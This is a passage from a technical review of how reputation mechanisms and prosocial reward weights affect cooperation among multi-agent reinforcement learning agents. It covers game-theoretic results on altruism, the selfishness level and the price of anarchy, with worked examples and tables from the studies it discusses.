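Groups can divide the cleaning by taking turns or by giving each member a stretch of river. The turn-taking score is 0 if the same player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five go in strict rotation. The territoriality score is 0 if everyone uses the same parts of the river and 1 if their areas don't overlap. In the identifiable condition, both agents and people scored higher for turn-taking and lower for territoriality, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more.

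The human scores are weak evidence of turn-taking. Human groups scored 0.58 when anonymous and 0.62 when identifiable, while five players who are equally likely to make each trip would be expected to score about 0.59 without coordinating. The expected score is lower if some players go more often than others. On average, then, the human groups were close to a random order in both conditions. The agents' score of 0.75 is clearer evidence of rotation.

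Hughes and colleagues think turn-taking is common because it is easy to learn. When a cleaner leaves the river, apples soon become scarce unless another agent takes over, and an agent in the orchard can learn to treat the cleaner's departure as its cue to start cleaning. Agents exploring at random rarely stay in five separate parts of the river, so they have little chance to learn that dividing it into territories would also work.

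The penalty probably also pushes agents to take turns. An agent that has just cleaned has a high record and can go and eat. While others clean, its record fades but the average stays high, so it starts to lose points until it goes back to the river. People played without this penalty, and the order in which they cleaned was closer to random.

### Was it the motive?

Both projects showed agents each other's records, but only the Clean Up agents had a built-in incentive to respond to them, in the form of a penalty. This is the most plausible explanation for the different results, but the projects also differed in the game, the group size and the kind of record. A count of cleaning steps is much easier to learn from than a score that combines picking, sparing and tagging. The Clean Up study didn't test agents with visible records and no penalty, which would have been the most useful control.

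Fines are another possible explanation. Clean Up agents could still fine each other, and fines may be easier to aim at free-riders when everyone is identifiable. Hughes and colleagues left fining unchanged because their reputation mechanism doesn't need it to work, but the comparison between conditions doesn't show how much fines contributed.

They also argue that the penalty mainly nudges agents during training, so that the group tries cleaning often enough to discover its benefits. They report that by the end the penalty is very small compared with the reward from apples. This is hard to reconcile with the published formula, under which an agent one unit behind the average loses about 2.7 points per step. A single step of cleaning raises an agent's own record by a whole unit, and the average identifiable agent earned only about 0.12 points per step from the game. Unless the code scales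 the penalty down, it must have been more than a nudge and often outweighed the reward from apples.

The human participants received no penalty. On a seven-point scale, they rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.03 when they were identifiable and 1.82 when they were anonymous. Hughes and colleagues found no significant change in returns between the first and last episodes of either condition. People seem to have arrived already caring about their records, or at least knowing that others might, whereas an agent that starts with a random network has no earlier experience to draw on.

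The designers also decided what the agents should care about. They gave every agent a measure of cleaning, so none had to discover that cleaning was admirable. Hughes and colleagues list this shared knowledge of the norm as a limitation and hope that future agents can develop their own norms.

### Agents that learn to rate each other

Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the agents decide the ratings. The 400 agents are placed on a grid, and each plays a two-player game with its four neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get 0. If only one cooperates, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. In the prisoner's dilemma, T is greater than 1 and S is negative, so an agent scores more by defecting whatever its neighbour does.

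After each round, agents rate their neighbours, and an agent's reputation is a running average of the ratings it receives, between 0 and 1. Each agent has one network that decides whether to cooperate and another that gives ratings. The first learns from the payoff multiplied by

w + (1 − w) × reputation,

where the researchers choose w. At w = 1 reputation makes no difference, and lower values make a bad reputation more expensive.

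Suppose w = 0.5, T = 1.3 and all four neighbours cooperate. Cooperating earns 4 points and defecting earns 5.2. If cooperators have a reputation of 0.75 and defectors 0.1, the cooperator's reward after scaling is 4 × 0.875 = 3.5 and the defector's is 5.2 × 0.55 = 2.86. Cooperation then gives the higher reward, as long as the agents have learned to rate defectors badly.

The agents learn how to rate their neighbours from the consequences of their ratings. A rating can't help the agent that gives it until the neighbour changes its behaviour, so training alternates between decisions and ratings. The agents first update their decisions in response to their current reputations. They then play again, and each agent adjusts its ratings according to how its neighbours' new behaviour affects its own payoff. An agent that makes defection less rewarding for its neighbours ends up with more cooperative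 neighbours.

The published formula for this second step subtracts the average payoff per neighbour from the payoff from each neighbour, then adds up the differences. Those differences always add up to zero, so as printed, the only thing left to train the ratings is a penalty for disagreeing with other raters. The code presumably treats each neighbour separately.

In the plotted runs, cooperation declined at first because the agents hadn't yet learned to rate defectors badly. Once they had, clusters of cooperators formed and grew. Defectors ended with reputations below 0.1, while cooperators averaged about 0.75 even at T = 1.37. But when the temptation was greater, agents had more trouble identifying cooperators. Cooperators' rewards then fell quickly, and cooperation could die out.

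Ren and colleagues penalised agents for rating a neighbour differently from how others rated it. They varied the penalty's weight from 0 to 1, and agents cooperated most at 0.2. At T = 1.37, giving agreement as much weight as payoffs produced the worst result. Shared opinions make reputations more reliable, but an agent that gives agreement too much weight has less incentive to identify who is exploiting it.

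Ren and colleagues also ran a version in which agents could see reputations but reputations didn't affect their rewards, which is close to the control missing from the Clean Up study. The table shows the share of choices that were cooperative after training.

| What agents had | Mild dilemma (T = 1.1, S = −0.1) | Harsh dilemma (T = 1.3, S = −0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' past actions only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
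| Visible reputations, no effect on reward | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Reputations that also scaled rewards | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Visible records alone were enough when defecting brought only a small gain, but they didn't help at all when the gain was larger. The failure in Harvest therefore doesn't show that they never work without a motive. The result in the bottom row is less surprising, because scaling the rewards changes the game so that cooperating is more rewarding if the agents rate each other sensibly.

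This also limits how far the norm comes "from the bottom up". Ren and colleagues say that "good" and "bad" are at first labels with no inherent meaning. But they designed the simulation so that a high rating increases an agent's reward from any positive payoff. The agents learned whom to rate highly without having to discover that a high rating was worth having.

### Agents that learn to use reputations

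A good reputation can also lead other agents to help its holder, as indirect reciprocity requires. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) do not change the rewards but use a fixed rule for assessing reputations. Their agents learn when to help in the donation game, where a helper loses 1 point and the recipient gains 10.

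The population has a majority group of 45 agents and a minority group of 5. A donor knows whether the recipient belongs to its own group and whether the recipient's reputation is good or bad. For each of these four situations, the agent keeps an estimate of the value of helping and another of refusing, and it chooses the option with the higher estimate. With this method, called Q-learning, each agent has eight numbers to learn, whereas a Clean Up agent has to interpret an image.

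Learning to help is difficult mainly because the helper takes a loss at once, while any benefit comes later and from someone else. Smit and Santos deal with this by having each recipient credit the help it receives to its own last action. If an agent's estimates start at zero, helping once lowers its estimate for helping to −0.1, because the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the loss of 1. If another agent then helps it, the estimate rises to 0.91. If the agent instead refuses to help and the next donor refuses to help it, its estimate for refusing stays at 0.

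This shortcut is sensible because each new action changes the agent's reputation, so its last action is probably the one that earned the help. But it specifies in advance which action gets the credit, something the Harvest agents had to work out for themselves. A Harvest agent that leaves an apple on the tree may meet a friendlier neighbour hundreds of steps later, after many other actions that could equally have been the cause.

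After 250,000 interactions, populations under stern judging reached high levels of cooperation and fairness. Smit and Santos measure fairness by dividing the worse-off group's average payoff by the better-off group's. The results were less consistent when they used stern judging within groups and image scoring between them. Some populations still became cooperative and fair, but often only the majority group benefited from cooperation. The agents used the same learning rule in each case, so the assessment rule accounts for the difference.

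Stern judging collapsed in earlier simulations where each agent kept its own opinions of the others. Here a single record holds everyone's reputation, and agents misread it only 1 per cent of the time, so they can't develop lasting disagreements. The payoffs also favour helping, because the recipient gains ten times what the helper gives up. An agent comes out ahead if helping raises its chance of receiving help by more than 10 percentage points.

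A fixed rule doesn't guarantee cooperation among learners, since Ren and colleagues report that predefined norms failed to produce it on their grid. The two studies differ in the game, who meets whom and how agents learn, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

### What the researchers supplied

None of the four projects left everything to learning. They differ in which part of the reputation system the researchers wrote by hand.

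| Project | What counts as good conduct | Why a good record pays |
|---|---|---|
| Dougherty and colleagues | Fixed rules about apples and tagging | Only if neighbours learn to respond to it |
| McKee and colleagues | A fixed count of cleaning | A built-in penalty for trailing the average |
| Ren and colleagues | Agents learn the ratings | A built-in link between reputation and reward |
| Smit and Santos | A fixed assessment rule | Help from others, which agents credit to their last action |

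Some agents cooperated at high rates without any change to the payoffs. The Q-learners did, and so did the agents of Ren and colleagues in the mild dilemma, when they could see reputations that had no effect on rewards. In Clean Up, by contrast, an agent that falls below the average loses points even if no other agent ever reacts to its record, so the penalty acts something like a built-in preference for conforming.

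Hiding agents' records doesn't cleanly separate reputation from prosocial weight, because a wish to match the group's cleaning also fades when agents can't see the group's average. The fall in cleaning under anonymity shows that the Clean Up agents were responding to information about each other's conduct, but not that they expected better treatment in return.

The Q-learning result is closer to indirect reciprocity, but it comes from a game in which a single choice either helps or doesn't. Smit and Santos point out that in longer games it is hard to assign a cost and benefit to each action, and therefore hard to decide which actions deserve punishment.

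## In theory, how much should agents weigh the welfare of others?

A prosocial weight works without records or an assessment rule, but the designer has to set it, and the best setting depends on the game. As the weight rises, group welfare may jump once and then stay level, climb to a peak and then fall, or move up and down irregularly.

Theorists work out these curves by looking for equilibria, where no agent can improve its own objective by changing only its own behaviour. A prosocial weight changes the objective, so it can change which outcomes are equilibria. Group welfare is still the sum of the agents' original rewards.

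### A threshold and a plateau

In the linear public goods game, an agent that contributes one more unit pays 1, and every member of the group, including the contributor, receives r/n. If agents keep a share s of their own reward and split the rest equally among the others, the extra unit changes the contributor's objective by

s × (r/n − 1) + (1 − s) × (r/n) = r/n − s.

The agent therefore contributes everything if s is below r/n and nothing if s is above it. The other agents' contributions don't appear in the formula, so they make no difference to the decision.

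With five agents and r = 2, the threshold is s = 0.4, equivalent to a weight of a = 0.375 on each other agent's reward. At s = 0.41, nobody contributes and each agent ends with 1. At s = 0.39, everyone contributes everything and each ends with 2. Further concern for others doesn't increase contributions, because the agents have nothing left to give. It also does no harm, because each unit contributed is worth 2 to the group.

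In larger groups, agents have to give away more of their reward but need only somewhat more concern for each other member. With 100 agents and r = 2, they contribute only if s is below 0.02, so each has to give away more than 98 per cent of its reward. Because that amount is split among 99 others, the weight on each of them only has to rise from 0.375 to about 0.495.

The effect of group size also depends on the kind of benefit. Suppose each cooperator gives up c and every other member receives b, regardless of group size. An agent cooperates if a is above c/(b(n − 1)). With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third in a pair but one twelfth in a group of five, because the same sacrifice helps four others instead of one. On the other scale, the threshold is s = 0.75 for any group size.

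Contributions rise in steps instead of a single jump if an agent's first contributions are worth more than its later ones. Willis and colleagues include such a game in their 2025 paper. Suppose five agents have one unit each, and the game multiplies the first half-unit each agent contributes by 4 and the second by 2. Agents give nothing if s is above 0.8, half if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and everything if it is below 0.4. Each agent ends with 1 unit if they all give nothing, 2.5 if they give half, and 3 if they give everything. Agents that keep most of their own reward can therefore still achieve three quarters of the possible gain.

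### How much self-interest can a dilemma tolerate?

Two measures turn this threshold into a property of the game. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add α times the group's total payoff to each agent's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some equilibrium gives the group its best possible total. For the linear public goods game it is

(1 − r/n)/(r − 1),

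or 0.6 with five agents and r = 2. The group's total includes the agent's own payoff, so the agent counts itself 1.6 times and each of the others 0.6 times. Dividing 0.6 by 1.6 gives 0.375, the same threshold as before.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose the self-interest level, which is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while the best choice for the group remains the best choice for each agent, whatever the others do. In the linear game, it is r/n. The self-interest level is lower when the dilemma is harder, unlike the selfishness level, which is higher. They also let agents give different shares to different recipients. In some of their games, the right pattern of transfers stops the problem from getting harder as the group grows, but in others the agents have to give away almost all their rewards. In a 2025 paper, they estimate the self-interest level of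 grid games by training agents.

The two measures can disagree, because one requires only that a good equilibrium exist, while the other requires cooperation to be the best choice whatever the partner does. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1.5 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. Let a be the weight an agent puts on its partner's payoff. If its partner cooperates, the agent compares 3 + 3a with 4, so it cooperates if a is above one third. If its partner defects, it compares 4a with 1.5 + 1.5a, so it cooperates only if a is above 0.6.

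At a = 0.5, two cooperators keep cooperating and two defectors keep defecting. The selfishness level corresponds to the threshold of one third, and the self-interest level to the threshold of 0.6. A designer who can't control whether the agents start by cooperating should aim for the higher threshold.

Neither measure indicates how much the group stands to lose. Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level is independent of the ratio between the best possible total and the total in the best equilibrium. For any positive selfishness level and any ratio above 1, they construct a game that has both. A dilemma with large losses can therefore take less concern for others to solve than one with small losses.

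### A peak at equal weighting

In the linear game, the hundredth unit contributed is worth as much as the first. Most public goods have diminishing returns. For example, when a river is nearly clean, a second cleaner achieves less than the first did.

Suppose five agents hold 20 units each, and total contributions of C produce a total benefit of 10√C, which the game splits equally. One more unit raises the total benefit by 5/√C, and each agent gets a fifth of that. By the same reasoning as before, agents keep contributing until the return to each member equals s. In equilibrium, therefore,

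5/√C = 5s, which gives C = 1/s².

The group's net gain is the total benefit minus the contributions.

| Share kept (s) | Weight on each other agent (a) | Contributions | Total benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 0.375 | 6.25 | 25 | 18.75 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gain is highest at s = 0.2, where each agent weighs everyone's welfare equally, including its own. At s = 0.1, agents give away everything they have and get the same amount back, so they do worse than selfish agents, who gain 9.

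The last unit contributed at s = 0.1 shows where the loss comes from. It costs the contributor 1 and returns 0.1 to each of the five agents, so the group loses 0.5. The contributor loses 0.9 after its own return, and the other four agents gain 0.4 in total. But the contributor gives their gains 2.25 times the weight of its own losses, and 2.25 × 0.4 = 0.9, so the contribution seems just worthwhile. The contributor counts the benefit to others correctly but gives too little weight to its own costs. When all five agents do this, nobody's costs get their full weight.

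By contrast, if agents weigh everyone's welfare equally, each agent's objective is the group's total welfare divided by n, so each contributes exactly when doing so increases that total.

Over the range in the table, the net gain is 25 − 16(1 − a)². The gain is 21 when agents give others half weight and 24 at three-quarters weight, so agents can get most of the benefit with much less than equal weighting. Near the peak, setting the weight slightly too high or too low reduces the gain very little.

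In this game, an intermediate prosocial weight is best only if the scale extends beyond equal weighting. If a designer considers only values of a from 0 to 1, the best value is the highest, 1.

### Restraint can also go too far

A shared resource produces a similar peak, but with underuse instead of excessive contributions. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each agent takes a fraction of a resource. If the fractions add up to X, each unit taken is worth 1 − X, so the group's total is X(1 − X). The highest possible total is 0.25, when the agents together take half the resource.

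If all agents have weight a, and the resource still has some value, their total take in equilibrium is

X = n/(n + 1 + a(n − 1)).

Five selfish agents together take five sixths of the resource and receive only 0.139. At a = 0.5 they take five eighths and receive 0.234, and at a = 1 they take exactly half. At a = 2 they take about 36 per cent and receive 0.230, because each leaves so much for the others that some value is wasted.

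Apt and Schäfer report that the selfishness level of this game is infinite, meaning that no amount of sharing in the group's welfare will lead the players to an optimum. This is correct because, under their formula, an agent always counts itself slightly more than the others, so the group never quite reaches the optimum of half. But it can come very close. Setting α = 1 (equivalent to a = 0.5) achieves 94 per cent of the best total, and α = 9 achieves 99.8 per cent.

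Matching pennies, a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, also has an infinite selfishness level. Concern for others can't help there because the players' total payoff never changes. Because the selfishness level requires the exact optimum, it can't distinguish that game from the commons, where placing a moderate weight on others' welfare removes nearly all the welfare loss.

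### Traps that caring agents can't leave alone

The commons has another equilibrium, in which all five agents try to take the whole resource. The resource is then worth nothing, and would still be worth nothing if one agent stopped. No agent therefore has a reason to change alone, however much weight it gives the others' welfare, although all five would gain if they held back together.

In that case, concern for others doesn't help. In other cases, it can keep agents in a bad outcome that selfish agents would leave. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) shows this with a cost-sharing game. Suppose five users can choose between a facility that costs 8 to run and one that costs 1. The users of each facility split its cost equally.

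If all five use the expensive facility, each pays 1.6. A selfish user moves to the cheap one and pays 1. The remaining four now pay 2 each, so they have even more reason to move, and eventually all five use the cheap facility and split its cost of 1.

A fully altruistic user stays where it is. If it left alone, the group would pay for both facilities, and the total would rise from 8 to 9. Its own payment would fall by 0.6, but the other four would pay 1.6 more between them. A user therefore stays if a is above 0.6/1.6, or 0.375.

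The same weight also solves the linear public goods game with five agents and r = 2. Setting a = 0.5 for both games would double everyone's payoff in the public goods game, but could leave users of the expensive facility paying eight times as much as necessary.

The selfishness level doesn't reflect this problem. It is zero here because users who all start at the cheap facility will stay there even if they are selfish. The trapped users lack a way to move together, and caring more about each other doesn't provide one. The seven-player version of Clean Up has a similar difficulty, because one agent cleaning alone can't reduce the pollution.

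### Worst and best equilibria

The price of anarchy measures how bad such traps can be. It is the ratio of the group's total cost in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total. Chen and colleagues use a prosocial weight equivalent to a, and they calculate the ratio from users' actual costs, excluding users' concern for each other. For cost-sharing games with n users, the worst possible ratio is n/(1 − a). With five users, it is 5 if they are selfish (a = 0) and 10 at a = 0.5, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1.

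Concern also worsens the bound in linear congestion games, which are simple models of traffic. Each driver chooses a route, and the delay on each road rises in a straight line with the number of drivers using it. If all drivers have the same weight, the price of anarchy is

(5 + 4a)/(2 + a).

It rises from 2.5 for selfish drivers to 2.8 at a = 0.5 and 3 at a = 1. Chen and colleagues credit the upper bound to Caragiannis and colleagues and give a small network that reaches it.

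The network has three drivers, three slow roads and three fast roads. On a slow road, each driver's delay is 1.5 times the number of drivers on that road, and on a fast road it equals the number of drivers. The factor of 1.5 makes the example reach the bound at a = 0.5. Each driver can take a short route with one slow road and one fast road, or a long route with two slow roads and one fast road.

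| Drivers' choices | Delay for a driver that switches | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| All take the long route | 7 before switching | 21 |
| One switches to the short route | 6.5 | 21.5 |
| All switch | 2.5 | 7.5 |

A selfish driver switches to save 0.5, even though joining roads that the other two are using adds 1 to their combined delay. The other two then gain by switching as well, and the total falls from 21 to 7.5. If a is above 0.5, the first driver stays on the long route to spare the others, and the total remains at 21.

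By contrast, the best equilibrium tends to improve as drivers care more about each other. Chen and colleagues prove that its total delay is at most 2/(1 + a) times the minimum, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as a rises from 0 to 1. Drivers who care about each other are less willing to disrupt an arrangement for a small private gain, which helps both good and bad arrangements persist.

For each value of a, the rising bound is set by the worst equilibrium in the worst network, so it doesn't show how a particular group fares as its members become more caring. In Chen and colleagues' example, the delays on the slow roads change with a. If the network is fixed, with slow-road delays of 1.5 per driver, the worst total is 7.5 until a reaches 0.5, then jumps to 21 and stays there. In other networks, more concern may only help.

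A worst-case bound also doesn't indicate how often agents end up in the worst equilibrium. Drivers that start on the short routes, for example, never reach it. The bound also limits the long-run average cost when agents learn through repeated play, provided none could have done noticeably better by sticking to one fixed choice. The average may still be much lower than the bound.

### When one agent can improve matters alone

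In symmetric singleton congestion games, each driver picks one road from the same set. If drivers don't choose at random, the price of anarchy is 4/(3 + a), which falls from about 1.33 to 1 as a rises from 0 to 1.

An example with two drivers shows why. Road A takes 2 minutes however many drivers use it, while road B takes 1 minute for each driver on it. If both drivers choose B, each trip takes 2 minutes. If one of them moves to A, its own trip still takes 2 minutes, but the other driver's trip drops to 1. A selfish driver therefore has no reason to move, but a driver that gives any positive weight to the other's welfare does. The move cuts the total travel time from 4 minutes to 3.

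The three-driver network gives the opposite result because the first driver to switch makes the others worse off until they switch too. In the two-driver example, as in the linear public goods game, a single agent's move towards the better outcome helps the others immediately.

Even in singleton games, altruists that choose at random can get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose five drivers each pick one of five roads at random, and each road takes 1 minute for every driver on it. Their expected total travel time is 9 minutes, compared with 5 if each takes a different road. No driver can lower the expected total by settling on one road while the others keep choosing at random. As the numbers of drivers and roads grow together, the ratio of the expected total to the lowest possible total approaches 2. Chen and colleagues use this example to show that the price of anarchy with random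 choices is at least 2 at every level of altruism.

Rahn and Schäfer (2013), in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*, identify games where concern for others doesn't change the guarantee. In a social contribution game, each agent's cost equals the cost its participation adds for the group. The combined cost to the others is the same whatever the agent chooses, so giving weight to that cost doesn't change the agent's choice. Rahn and Schäfer also study agents that care more about some individuals than others. In linear congestion games, this selective concern raises the worst-case ratio to 17/3, or about 5.7, compared with at most 3 when everyone has the same concern for everyone else.

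### Friends who protect the wrong computers

Selective concern can also make welfare rise and fall within a single game. *On the Windfall and Price of Friendship* (Meier, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) studies computer owners who decide whether to buy protection against a virus. The virus starts at a random computer and, if that computer is unprotected, spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach without passing through a protected one. Owners also count the costs of their direct neighbours in the network, multiplied by a friendship factor F between 0 and 1.

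The windfall of friendship is the total cost of the worst equilibrium among selfish owners divided by the total cost of the worst equilibrium among friends. Meier and colleagues prove that this ratio is never below 1 in this game, so friendship never raises the total cost of the worst equilibrium. But stronger friendship can reduce that cost less than weaker friendship does.

In their example, the network is a star, with one computer in the centre and the others connected only to it. Suppose there are five computers, protection costs 3.25 and an infection costs 5. An unprotected owner's expected cost is then 1 for each computer in their unprotected cluster, including their own.

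| Friendship factor | Who is unprotected in the worst equilibrium | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/16 | The centre and two outer computers | 15.5 |
| Between 1/16 and 1/4 | All four outer computers | 7.25 |
| Above 1/4 | The centre and one outer computer | 13.75 |

The cheapest solution is to protect only the centre, which cuts the outer computers off from each other. When the centre and two outer computers are unprotected, each of their owners has an expected cost of 3. Protection would cost the central owner 0.25 more than going without, but it would reduce each outer owner's expected cost from 3 to 1. The central owner therefore buys protection if F is above 1/16, and the outer owners no longer need any.

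If F is above 1/4, one of those two outer owners instead buys protection, paying an extra 0.25 to save the central owner 1. This leaves the central owner in a cluster of two. Protection would now cost the central owner 1.25 more than going without it and save its remaining unprotected neighbour only 1, so the central owner doesn't buy it. Three outer owners have paid for protection they wouldn't have needed if the central owner had paid instead.

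An intermediate friendship factor gives the best result here because it removes the worse equilibrium. The better one, in which only the centre is protected, exists at every value of F. Meier and colleagues find that the irregularity disappears, and the windfall rises steadily with friendship, if owners with more friends give each friend less weight. Their simulations suggest that friends usually take longer than selfish owners to reach an equilibrium.

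### Mixed groups that never settle

These results mostly assume that all agents put the same weight on others' welfare. When weights differ, there may be no equilibrium. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2009) gives an example with two identical roads, three selfish drivers and one altruist who cares only about total delay. Each road takes 4 minutes with one driver, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four.

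With two drivers on each road, the total is 32 minutes. The altruist can reduce this to 31 by joining the other road, which leaves three drivers at 9 minutes and one at 4. But a selfish driver on the crowded road can then cut its delay from 9 minutes to 8 by switching roads. This restores two drivers on each road, and the altruist moves again.

Hoefer and Skopalik prove that this can't happen if every delay rises linearly with the number of drivers. In their example, drivers keep switching roads only when the group mixes selfish drivers and altruists. Four selfish drivers would settle with two on each road, and four altruists would settle with three on one road and one on the other.

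## In experiments with learning agents, which prosocial weights give the best group results?

In theory, if all agents weigh everyone's rewards equally, the best outcome for the group is an equilibrium, because no agent can raise the total by changing its own behaviour. But learning agents have to find that outcome by trial and error while the others are learning too. If a group does better when agents give less weight to others' rewards, then under equal weighting either the agents are stuck in a worse equilibrium that no agent can escape by changing only its own behaviour, or sharing rewards has made the game harder to learn.

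In most of the experiments, the group's results improve sharply as the prosocial weight rises from zero. The effect near equal weighting varies more between experiments.

### Lowering self-interest in steps

Willis and colleagues designed their 2025 experiments to measure the self-interest level, the largest share s of its own reward that each agent can keep while the group still cooperates fully. They used three games from Melting Pot, a public collection of multi-agent games. Commons Harvest and Clean Up had seven agents each, and Externality Mushrooms had five. In Commons Harvest, apples grow in six patches, and a patch never regrows once the agents have taken all its apples.

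Training began with one agent, and the researchers gradually added more. Each agent kept all of its own reward. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four still harvested sustainably, but groups of five or more stripped the orchard. In a larger group, an agent that picks too much bears a smaller share of the loss from slower regrowth.

The main experiment started with these selfish groups. The researchers lowered s in steps and trained the agents for another 9,000 episodes, or 18 million time steps, at each value. They started with selfish agents to make the test hard. If agents that have learned to strip an orchard switch to restraint at some value of s, restraint at that value probably doesn't depend on a lucky start.

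The researchers ran each game five times and found the value of s with the highest average return. They then used Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with one reference, to see which other values did significantly worse. The self-interest level is the largest s that did not do significantly worse. The table gives the average returns around that level and the equivalent weight a on each other agent's reward.

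| Share kept (s) | Weight on each other agent (a) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.2 | 208 | not reported |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | not reported | 4,313 |

In Commons Harvest, the average return nearly doubled as s fell from 0.33 to 0.29, then stayed about level. The returns at 0.25 and 0.22 were not significantly worse than the best, and with only five runs, a gap of 30 points could easily be due to chance. This plateau resembles the threshold in the linear public goods game. Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. Returns at 0.33 varied widely between runs, which suggests that only some groups had recovered at that level.

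Clean Up has a similar plateau, with a self-interest level between 0.25 and 0.29. The result at s = 0.29 was significantly worse under the researchers' threshold of 0.1 (p = 0.06). Under the more common threshold of 0.05, the difference would not be significant, and Clean Up would have the same self-interest level as Commons Harvest.

Externality Mushrooms has no self-interest level because, by the researchers' definition, it is not a social dilemma. A selfish agent already does best in the long run by eating the green mushrooms that benefit everyone. Returns fell slightly as agents shared more, and the researchers suggest that sharing only made it harder for agents to learn what was in their own interest. In groups that combined agents trained to cooperate with agents trained selfishly, the total return was highest with one selfish agent.

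One weakness of the step-by-step method is that agents at a low s have also had more practice than agents at a high s. A second experiment avoids this by putting agents that had only ever played alone straight into the seven-player games. These agents didn't learn to cooperate without sharing, but they did at the self-interest level and with a full team reward. They also learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more than the self-interest level, though this took longer, so agents with no selfish history can cooperate with slightly less sharing than at that level.

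In both games, the best results in this second experiment came at the self-interest level rather than with the team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that agents learn more easily when they keep more of their own reward. The experiment compared only four values of s, so it is only weak evidence that results peak below equal weighting.

### An apparent peak at 75°

In the social value orientation (SVO) experiments that McKee and colleagues published in 2020, group results seem to rise and then fall as agents become more prosocial. Each agent receives a penalty, weighted by w, for missing its target angle. An agent with a target of 75° meets it when the other agents' average reward is about 3.7 times its own.

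The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. Every agent in a uniform population had the same target, while the targets in mixed populations varied around a mean, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The games were Clean Up and HarvestPatch, the version of Harvest with separate patches.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Clean Up return | Clean Up equality |
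|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

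In Clean Up, mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned more than three times as much as uniform 90° populations and divided the rewards far more evenly. In HarvestPatch, the uniform 90° populations had the highest return. The mixed 75° populations earned a quarter less, but their equality score was 0.76, compared with 0.29 for the uniform populations.

The researchers ran uniform populations only at 0°, 45° and 90°, and mixed populations only with means from 15° to 75°. They did not test a uniform 75° population, so the high return in Clean Up could come from the lower mean, the variety of targets, or both.

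The evidence that can separate the effect of the mean target from the effect of variety slightly favours the mean. At 45°, the only mean tested in both uniform and mixed populations, variety made little difference compared with the differences among the mixed populations. Among the mixed populations in Clean Up, a wider spread of targets didn't significantly change the benefit of a higher mean. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread helped a little when the mean was already high. But even the least varied mixed populations had some spread, and a small amount may be enough.

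McKee and colleagues also compared median returns, which were 27.8 in mixed HarvestPatch populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Clean Up, the medians were 14.4 for mixed populations and 4.2 for uniform ones. These figures combine populations with very different targets, so they don't isolate the effect of variety either.

Some of the difference between the two games probably comes from the formula. An agent can reach a 90° target by earning nothing, as long as the others earn something, and the formula doesn't reward it for helping them earn more. In HarvestPatch, an agent that stops eating leaves apples to regrow, so earning nothing helps the group. In Clean Up, apples won't grow unless someone cleans the river.

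Five agents with 90° targets also can't all meet them, because someone has to earn the reward. McKee and colleagues report that most agents in these populations worked for the group while a few specialised in collecting the apples. The only target between 0° and 90° that all members of a group can meet at once is 45°.

The weight w also worked best at an intermediate value, 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Clean Up. The researchers tuned these values on uniform 90° populations and then used them for all the others. A different w might suit a 45° or 75° population better, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the angle. The tuning should have favoured the uniform 90° populations, which makes the finding that they were outperformed in Clean Up more convincing.

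McKee and colleagues then looked at how individual agents behaved in one mixed population for each game. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets spared more endangered apples and kept further from other agents. In Clean Up, they cleaned more and were more likely to leave for the river while they could still see apples to eat. High-target agents therefore did useful work as well as eating less.

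### Adding the others' rewards directly

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mainly studied agents that receive extra reward for influencing each other's actions. For comparison, they trained agents that put a weight between 0 and 2 on every other agent's reward. The best weight was 0.85 in both Clean Up and Harvest, each with five agents.

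A weight of 0.85 is close to equal weighting. In a group of five, it is equivalent to keeping 23 per cent of one's own reward, compared with 20 per cent under a team reward. Jaques and colleagues chose the weight together with the learning rate and other settings. They report only the best value, so it isn't clear how much worse a weight of 0.5 or 1 would have been.

The returns were also very unequal. In Clean Up, whenever a group earned more than 20 points in total, at least one agent got no apples and finished with zero points or fewer.

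### Why shared rewards are harder to learn from

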